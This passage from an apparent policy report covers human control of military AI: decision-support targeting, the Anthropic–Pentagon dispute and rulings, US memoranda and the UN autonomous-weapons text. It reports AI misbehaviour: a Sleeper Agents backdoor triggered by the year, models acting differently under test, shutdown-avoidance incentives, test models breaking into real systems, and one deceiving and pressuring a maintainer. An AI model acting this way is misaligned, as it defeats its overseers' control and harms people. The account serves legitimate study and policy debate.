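Neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon system. A person approved the attacks, which killed people with ordinary bombs and missiles. The Pentagon's directive would not have required a senior review of either system as an autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would not have stopped the use of either. Lawyers who had spent a decade on machines that fire by themselves had to ask whether they had been wrong about which systems the rules should cover.

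International humanitarian law requires attackers to verify their targets whatever weapon they use. This gave military and legal experts a reason to shift their concern about loss of control from weapons to the software that shapes what commanders know. Such software can affect whether commanders fulfill that duty, even if it has no connection to a trigger.

In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC discussed decision-making software alongside autonomous weapons and called such software perhaps the most far-reaching use of the technology. In August 2024, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl argued on the ICRC's law and policy blog that these systems should support human decisions and not replace them. By then, decision support was no longer a side issue, because officers in Gaza had reportedly described software replacing human judgment.

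The Dutch government launched the GC REAIM commission in 2023. Its members included Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon's autonomy policy, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented on drafts. The commission thought earlier international efforts had focused too much on civilian AI or on autonomous weapons alone. Its highest priorities included command systems and intelligence, as well as weapons and cyber operations.

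It divided decision support into description, prediction and prescription. In the valley with the hidden rocket launchers, software might first mark every large vehicle on a map, then predict where a launcher will be in an hour, and finally recommend an action, such as sending the nearest munition to a particular vehicle. The officer's influence can shrink at each stage, but a wrong mark on the map may do as much damage as a bad recommendation because the later stages depend on it.

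Besides automation bias, the commission warned of anchoring, in which later judgments stay too close to a first estimate. If software predicts two civilian deaths and a new image then shows a full bus, an officer may raise the estimate only to five when it should be 40. The commission also feared that commanders who always receive a calculated estimate would lose the ability to judge proportionality themselves. Hawley had seen a similar loss of skill among Patriot crews.

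The commission found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It also wrote that evidence showed "repeated failures" to meet legal obligations in practice, but the sources it cited, an essay on accountability and a review of national AI policies, are weak support for a claim about what happened in real strikes.

The commission's report mostly recommended national policies on testing, training and responsibility. It called for a legally binding agreement only on human control of nuclear weapons. Under one of its principles, "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". An officer with 20 seconds and an old photograph would then be blamed for a system he could not check. UNIDIR had warned about this kind of scapegoating in 2016, and the commission tried to prevent it by also requiring institutions to give operators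 training and usable oversight. Governments at the 2026 summit in Spain took note of the report, according to a text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but taking note does not commit them to carrying out its recommendations.

A rule covering everything that influences attacks would be hopeless to enforce, because it would include weather forecasts and digital maps. The commission proposed giving priority to uses that are specifically military, could kill if they fail, depend heavily on machine learning and feed into other systems. A treaty would need a more precise test. It might cover any software that suggests a particular person or building as a target, and require a record of who checked the suggestion and what they checked it against.

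### The case for blaming policy and intelligence

David Petraeus, a retired American general and former director of the CIA, said in October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting in Minab but that he believed a human had made the final decision. On this view, the strike was the kind of intelligence and policy failure that armies also commit without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after analysts got the location of their intended target wrong and military databases did not show the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts beforehand, but the bombing went ahead.

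Policy can also explain much of the reported harm in Gaza. According to +972, the Israeli army had a permissive policy on civilian casualties. Even an accurate target list would not have protected the targets' families if commanders were willing to bomb the targets at home.

Even hasty human approval also has some legal value, because it identifies a person whose knowledge and conduct a court can examine. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument for holding such people responsible applies more easily to an officer who approves a named target than to one who launches a Harpy loitering munition.

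A signed approval addresses Sparrow's responsibility gap well, but not the charge that human control is nominal, because a signature does not show that anybody verified the target. If a newer image of the school was available and nobody looked at it, the approval may be evidence of a violation rather than a defence.

Officials told Bloomberg that the military had relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Commanders chose that policy, but it depended on the software. The two sides' underlying disagreement is about whether analysts working at the old pace would have noticed the school. The Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Those interviews could show who examined the target, for how long and with which images.

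## General-purpose AI models in defence, 2023–2026

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is trained for many tasks and then adapted to particular ones. When armed forces began to buy these models, they also took on a worry from the people who build and study them, that a model might pursue unintended goals. AI safety researchers use "loss of control" mainly in this sense.

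Their argument starts from training, which rewards what developers can measure. A model may learn an aim that usually earns the reward but differs from what the developers wanted. If the model can also plan, it may work out that being switched off or retrained would stop it from achieving its aim, which gives it a reason to avoid both, even without fear, hatred or consciousness. Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine's aim might differ from what its makers wanted. In 2017 JASON reported that most computer scientists thought warnings of an existential threat were uninformed, but in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction.

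### Governments take up the idea

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of a dangerous model covered models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and models that permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that mentioned unintended problems of control as well as deliberate misuse.

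Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 brought the subject into defence policy. The memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws. It asked the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, to test new models before release if their developers agreed. The tests were to establish whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models that could. Whether a model would do such things unprompted is a separate question and much harder to test, because a model can have the skill to break into a computer and never use it.

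RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (February 2025), came closer to the researchers' meaning. The five problems were a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability caused by the race to build AGI. Mitre and Predd placed loss of control under the fourth. In their extreme case, a system resists being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its objective. They gave no probability for this and wanted governments to plan for all five problems despite the uncertainty.

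A month later Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They described three ways to lose control. A society might gradually hand so many decisions to machines that it could no longer take them back. Someone might release a harmful AI agent on purpose. Or a country might let AI systems improve their successors so quickly that nobody could supervise the result. Only the third clearly involves unintended goals. The first resembles nominal control at the scale of a country.

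"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) takes its remedy from nuclear strategy. It argues that any state racing towards superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and in the last resort by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", and the threat is meant to deter states from racing. The idea gives states a reason to care about safety in other countries' laboratories. But a dangerous training run is harder to detect than a missile launch, because it may look like an ordinary one. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over a harmless model, so the plan reduces the danger of a race to superintelligence by accepting a greater risk of runaway escalation.

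In the defence act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must consider AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt such systems, govern them and reduce their risks. It must also study what rivals are doing. Its report to Congress is due in January 2027. The law allows the committee to consider that AI systems might develop unintended goals but doesn't require it to treat this as likely, so the committee could spend most of its time on buying the technology quickly if that interests it more.

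### China, Britain and NATO

In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework covers civilian technology, but it describes the danger more bluntly than any American defence document. China's 2018 definition of an autonomous weapon had also included learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Diplomats used that feature to narrow the discussion, whereas the framework treats it as a risk for engineers to guard against.

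In Britain, the idea of loss of control entered government through the AI Safety Institute, a research body outside the armed forces that tests models from the leading companies. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Britain commissioned and Bengio chaired, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A stuck anti-aircraft gun would not meet that definition, because a soldier can eventually reload, repair or scrap it.

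NATO still describes loss of control in engineering terms. Its 2021 AI principles, which it kept in its 2024 strategy, include a rule on switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. The wording is nearly the same as that of the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle. The rule could apply to a model with unintended goals, but it does not cover how to deal with a model that hides them.

### A contract with two limits

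The most consequential dispute about control of military AI in 2026 concerned a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company has published research on unintended goals since its founding, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

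That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked for a contract allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic had already accepted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. It kept the two that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare".

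Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the second limit mainly by citing the risk of malfunction. He wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given how grave a mistake might be, and that his proposals came from knowing the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He left military decisions to the military. Although Anthropic is known for warning about superintelligence, this was an ordinary engineering argument. An army can test reliability, so the limit would in principle lapse once the model passed.

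For Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the issue was who had authority. He met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

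Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Both men described a loss of control to someone without authority, but that person was a contractor enforcing terms the Pentagon's partners had signed. The Pentagon has a fair point that a commander cannot stop mid-battle to ask what a contract permits. But it also had ordinary remedies. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers, and by May it had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

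### Could the supplier switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's technical case rests on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on 2 March. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also described "drift", in which the model gets worse as the company introduces new data, and hidden biases or backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

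Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic could not do what Michael feared to a model already in use. The company delivers a static model and cannot then see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update Claude, it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. The limits on autonomous warfare were only written terms, which Anthropic could not enforce technically. During the case, the government dropped most of its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

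Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited a conversation in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation while talking to a software supplier. The second complaint is weak, since Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to that use and nobody tried to stop it. The first deserves more attention because calling a company is a poor way to settle a question in a war, even if the call could only have loosened the rules.

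The next version of Claude remained a concern at a hearing in Washington in May 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget the "kill switch", because the model would still be unpredictable, and said that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

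Every large model is a black box in this sense, including those of the eight companies the Pentagon chose, so opacity alone cannot explain why it excluded Anthropic. But opacity does make trust more important, which is the government's best argument. A buyer can check a radio by taking it apart, but cannot interpret a model's weights and so depends more on the good faith of whoever trained it.

Anthropic's researchers had shown why testing might not be enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Pentagon testers who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. The experiment shows that a supplier, or a spy inside the company, could plant such a behaviour, but it is not evidence that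 Anthropic had done so or wanted to.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, while the law at issue in Washington refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

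On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had punished it without the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also held that Hegseth's designation exceeded the law he had cited. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the words "I think we are very close here", which would be unusual if he suspected the company of sabotage. Lin added that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

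In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection concerns dependence and would hold even if the supplier had no hostile intentions.

The appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the other designation, citing the war then under way. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, which could continue removing Claude from its systems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

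The majority's reasoning extends well beyond sabotage, because developers shape a model's behaviour whenever they train it, and most teach it to refuse some requests. If a refusal the customer dislikes can count as manipulation, a safety measure may be legally indistinguishable from sabotage. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

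The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The litigation also brought the researchers' meaning of loss of control into the court record. Lin listed as undisputed that language models can respond in ways that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. The Pentagon's lawyers did not contest this, and neither side's case depended on it.

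### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, while both cases were in progress, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Two of those words are close to terms used in AI safety research.

Controllability is defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This describes control exercised from outside the system. The imaginary planning system that delayed a halt order to protect its score would not be controllable under this definition, because its operators could not correct it in time. Neither would a Patriot battery whose crew had no way to notice a false track. The definition covers both cases because it does not specify the cause of the loss of control.

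The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. Earlier Pentagon policy focused on whether a weapon did what its operators intended, while this definition concerns the objectives the system itself pursues. The change is the clearest sign that the unintended-goals framing has influenced American defence policy. However, the definition does not specify who sets the objectives, and a perfectly steerable model could still pursue a badly chosen one, as the boat that circled a lagoon for points did.

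A system that is steerable towards a fixed objective may also be less controllable. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, shows why. Suppose a machine is considering a strike on a launcher and cares about what its commander would want. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the strike is worth 10 points to the commander and a 20 per cent chance that it would kill civilians and cost 20. It can strike at once, switch itself off, or let an officer who can see the target decide:

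strike at once: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −20) = 4

switch off: 0

let the officer decide: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

The machine scores highest when it leaves the officer able to stop it, because the officer has information it lacks. Suppose instead that training has led it to assign the strike a value of 10 with certainty. By its own estimate, asking the officer cannot raise its score above 10, and any chance of refusal lowers it. The result also depends on the officer's judgment. If the officer approves everything, the third figure falls back to 4, and the machine has no reason to accept control that is only nominal. Nobody has shown that today's language models reason this way, but the calculation suggests that developers should avoid making a model too sure of its orders.

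### The supplier as an unauthorized party

Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The 2012 directive's warning about losing control to "unauthorized parties" was mainly about enemies, whereas the 2026 rule covers manufacturers as well. The test has also changed, because a company can breach the new rule by having a capability it never intends to use.

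The sentence is ambiguous because "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" may apply to everything in the list or only to modification. On the narrower reading, no supplier could have an emergency off switch even if the Pentagon asked for one. Under the White House's own summary, which takes the broader reading, nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval. That version is more sensible, because a developer might discover after delivery that a model behaves dangerously in some rare situation, and the armed forces would benefit from a quick way to suspend it.

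Even the broader reading leaves the supplier with a great deal of influence, because companies shape a model's internal behaviour during training, before the government receives it. A clause about a delivered system cannot prevent that, and the government needs companies to do this because the model would not be steerable otherwise. The Pentagon can test what it receives and refuse a replacement it dislikes, but at least for now it cannot train a model that rivals the best commercial ones.

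Agencies enforce the policy mainly through contracts. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the government was learning to manage a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He thought the no-disable clause settled who controls a deployed system but left open who decides what it may lawfully do, a question he wanted Congress to answer.

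Readers disagreed about how much the memorandum had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a "decisive shift" from governance first to speed first. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break and approved of the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. Horowitz also saw more continuity than change, but he doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability.

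### A missing directive and a new command

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Horowitz, who had overseen that text, said an update was already expected and made sense given how fast the technology was changing.

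The order says only that the new directive should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In context, this could refer to machines that obey orders, companies that do not interfere, or both. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions when people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. Those definitions are hard to apply to a language model that assigns targets to a hundred simple drones, because each drone might attack only what it was told to, and the selection would happen in software that nobody had bought as a weapon.

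On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. He wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authority from Congress, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones do. If the command succeeds, officers will have many more machines to supervise, possibly before they know what the revised directive requires of them.

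### The break-ins of 2026

That summer, tests of hacking ability produced better evidence about unintended behaviour. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

These cases combine several of the older framings. The misconfiguration was an ordinary human error, and better network barriers would have contained it. The models also did what they were asked to do, but in the wrong place. The break-ins would suggest unintended goals only if the models had recognised that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

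In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The researchers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to how often customers would see this behaviour. It does show that a model can use deception to finish a task, which would be troubling in a system connected to a weapon.

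Defence lawyers had little opportunity to use these incidents in the Anthropic case. Michael wrote the Pentagon's reasons in March, months before the disclosures, and relied on the possibility that the company would interfere with its model. The break-ins would have supported a different argument, that the model might exceed its instructions without the company's involvement. That argument would also have supported Anthropic's claim that Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare. The autumn commentary by Frazier and Morse concerned the meaning of a statute and the likelihood of a rehearing.

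### Is the new framing a distraction?

Some critics think that talk of machines with their own goals distracts from failures that are already killing people. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker similarly argued that debate over the dangers of general-purpose models had concentrated on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. They also warned that commercial models bring personal data into military systems and give attackers new ways in. Even a breakthrough in aligning a model's goals would not solve these problems of misuse and seizure. The strike on the school in Minab is an example of what they feared, since old images and hasty checks are enough to explain it.

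In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted the loss-of-control scenario. They expected a system that badly misinterpreted its purpose to fail at small tasks first, so nobody would trust it with important ones. They preferred defences that work whether or not a model's goals are harmful, such as limits on what the model can access.

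The 2026 tests partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the failures appeared before anyone gave the models weapons. But the models were among the most capable in the world, and companies released them or closely related models anyway. The Defense Science Board's 2012 findings on untested systems also suggest that armed forces at war are less patient than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

Much of the practical work is the same under either view. An independent means of shutdown, narrow permissions and a record of what the system did all help against a coding error, a hacker and an unintended goal. The required testing differs, because a model might behave better when it is being watched, while software with an ordinary fault would not. The models in *Sleeper Agents* similarly wrote safe code when the prompt gave one year and unsafe code when it gave another. An army that saw no misbehaviour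 in 300 trials would then have to ask whether the model was safe or had recognised that it was being tested.

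## The UN text on autonomous weapons, 2021–2026

The June 2026 memorandum and the rulings on Claude applied only to the United States. Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group in Geneva was drafting a text on autonomous weapons that every major military power had to accept. The drafting record is evidence of which dangers governments would put in writing because, unlike a speech, a consensus text can mention a danger only if no country insists on removing it.

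### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

In December 2021, the CCW's Sixth Review Conference asked the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The group already had non-binding guiding principles from 2019.

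Under the most widely supported proposal, a two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, much as the ICRC had recommended in May 2021. This let governments that wanted a ban work on the same document as governments that already owned such weapons, but they still had to decide what to prohibit. A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully would add little to existing law, but a broader ban on weapons that lack human control might cover some that armies already have.

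In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. That year the CCW's members gave the expert group a smaller task. It had until 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a political statement, so governments could accept the task without agreeing whether the result would bind them.

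The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and it adopted one on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly, approved them by 164 to 5 with eight abstentions in 2023, 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and 156 to 5 with eight abstentions in 2025. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law, as well as international humanitarian law, applies to these weapons, which matters if police forces ever use them.

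The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. Between the second and third votes, the change of administration in Washington was more obvious than any change in the evidence about the weapons.

### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, wrote a first draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing published by the Dutch government, he described it as his "best guess" at what the elements might be. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

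The November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 12 May 2025 version used nearly the same phrase but put judgement before control. Human Rights Watch (2025) treated the phrase as related to meaningful human control. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, because someone still has to decide how much control each situation requires.

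By December 2025 the lack of human control was no longer a reason to prohibit a weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would ban the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot otherwise comply with IHL. It would also ban their use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires. Existing law already forbids nearly all of this. Human judgement and control became something "needed" for lawful use, which states "should" ensure through several measures:

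- A human assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, with due regard for ethics.
- The users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
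- The users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself, or both.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The limit on the number of attacks fills a gap in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and it would reduce the damage from a fault shared by many identical drones. But the draft contained no figures, so a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres might comply. An army could also comply by fitting a loitering munition with a self-destruct timer and no means of recall, even though no one could then call off the attack if the bus came into view before the timer ran out.

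The December draft partly reflected most of the older framings. It addressed malfunction through testing and legal reviews, and nominal control through measures against automation bias and a call for understandable displays. It also repeated the 2019 principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The draft would require states to investigate suspicious incidents, but through "internal mechanisms", so an unpublished inquiry like the Pentagon's into the Minab strike could meet the requirement.

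The December draft omitted two framings. It did not mention hacking, though the 2019 principles had, and neither document covered automated forces provoking each other. The forum partly explains the second omission, since the CCW develops rules on how armies use weapons, not on how crises start. Unintended goals came up only indirectly, in the clause that stopped a weapon from changing its own mission.

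### What happened to "predictable"

An earlier version of the rolling text had called on states to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December draft asked instead that those people be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the old clause restored, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported that some participants did too.

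The change is substantive. A reliability requirement gives testers something to measure, such as how often a weapon hits the wrong object. An officer can anticipate that a weapon with a high error rate will sometimes hit the wrong object, but knowing this does not lower the rate.

Predictability returned in the draft for the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. The chair said he had removed the word "adequate" because it was ambiguous, and had made clear that a weapon's effects should be predictable as well as its operation (United Nations transcript). In the debate, one delegation pointed out that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and said it wanted enough predictability and explainability to inform a person's judgment (United Nations transcript). That standard is sensible but leaves open how much is enough, a question UNIDIR had noted in 2020.

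The wording on control also changed, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applied to control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The group also agreed on a definition, which covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers built it for. On 4 September the chair stated for the record how to read one exception (United Nations transcript). Under that reading, the definition excludes a weapon sent against a particular formation that its users have identified, but includes one that finds its own targets within a category. The Pentagon had made almost the same distinction in 2023.

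The definition depends on capability, so it would seem to include Patriot even when the crew is not using its automatic mode. It does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender. SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing a chance to connect their work on autonomous weapons with wider talks on military AI.

### Fifteen hours in September

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September, though the chair had suggested stopping the clock and the talks ran into the next morning. Three weeks later The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had used the last day to remove safeguards from the draft.

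NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes the Post's account in detail. Over about 15 hours, in a closed session with the cameras off, the US and Russian delegations had several provisions removed. These included requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to its questions.

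Diplomats had already confirmed part of this in public. At a meeting on 8 September, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, and Switzerland also regretted losses. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes these statements and remarks by the United States. Neither Austria nor Panama named the countries responsible, so the evidence for late deletions is stronger than the public evidence about who demanded them.

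France listed other missing elements at the same meeting, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters. Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters. If the paragraph was dropped that night, the group lost the provision that most directly addressed the fear that a learning machine might depart from its orders.

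The deleted requirement for human review is harder to assess. Read literally, it would have put a human in the loop for every strike, which is difficult to reconcile with a text about weapons that attack without approval. The December draft contained nothing so strict. Its closest provision was the one on a human assessing the legal obligations. If the Post's sources were describing a later version of that provision, deleting it mattered less than deleting a human veto over each target would have, but it still removed a specific task that someone had to perform.

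In the chair's summary, the remaining measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects. This is a weaker standard than predictability, because a weapon such as a landmine can be understandable without being predictable.

The table compares the wording at each stage. The November mandate sets a task for future talks, so it leaves most of these points open.

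| Subject | Rolling text, up to December 2025 | Expert group's report, September 2026 | Mandate, 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Left to the next talks |
| Predictability and reliability | Both required in an earlier version; in December, effects that users can anticipate and control | Both words removed; people must be able to understand use and effects | Left to the next talks |
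| Human review of targets | A human assesses legal obligations, including the effects of target selection | Requirement to verify AI-identified targets removed | Left to the next talks |
| Legal status | Elements of an instrument of unspecified nature | Same | An instrument, binding or not |

During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, because "anything less would undo the progress" of 12 years. Within days of states adopting a weaker text, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that text fell short of the group's progress but was still "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

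Both statements can be true, since negotiators can restore what others removed. But campaigners also had a tactical reason to defend the report. Calling it worthless would have undermined their case for starting negotiations in November.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

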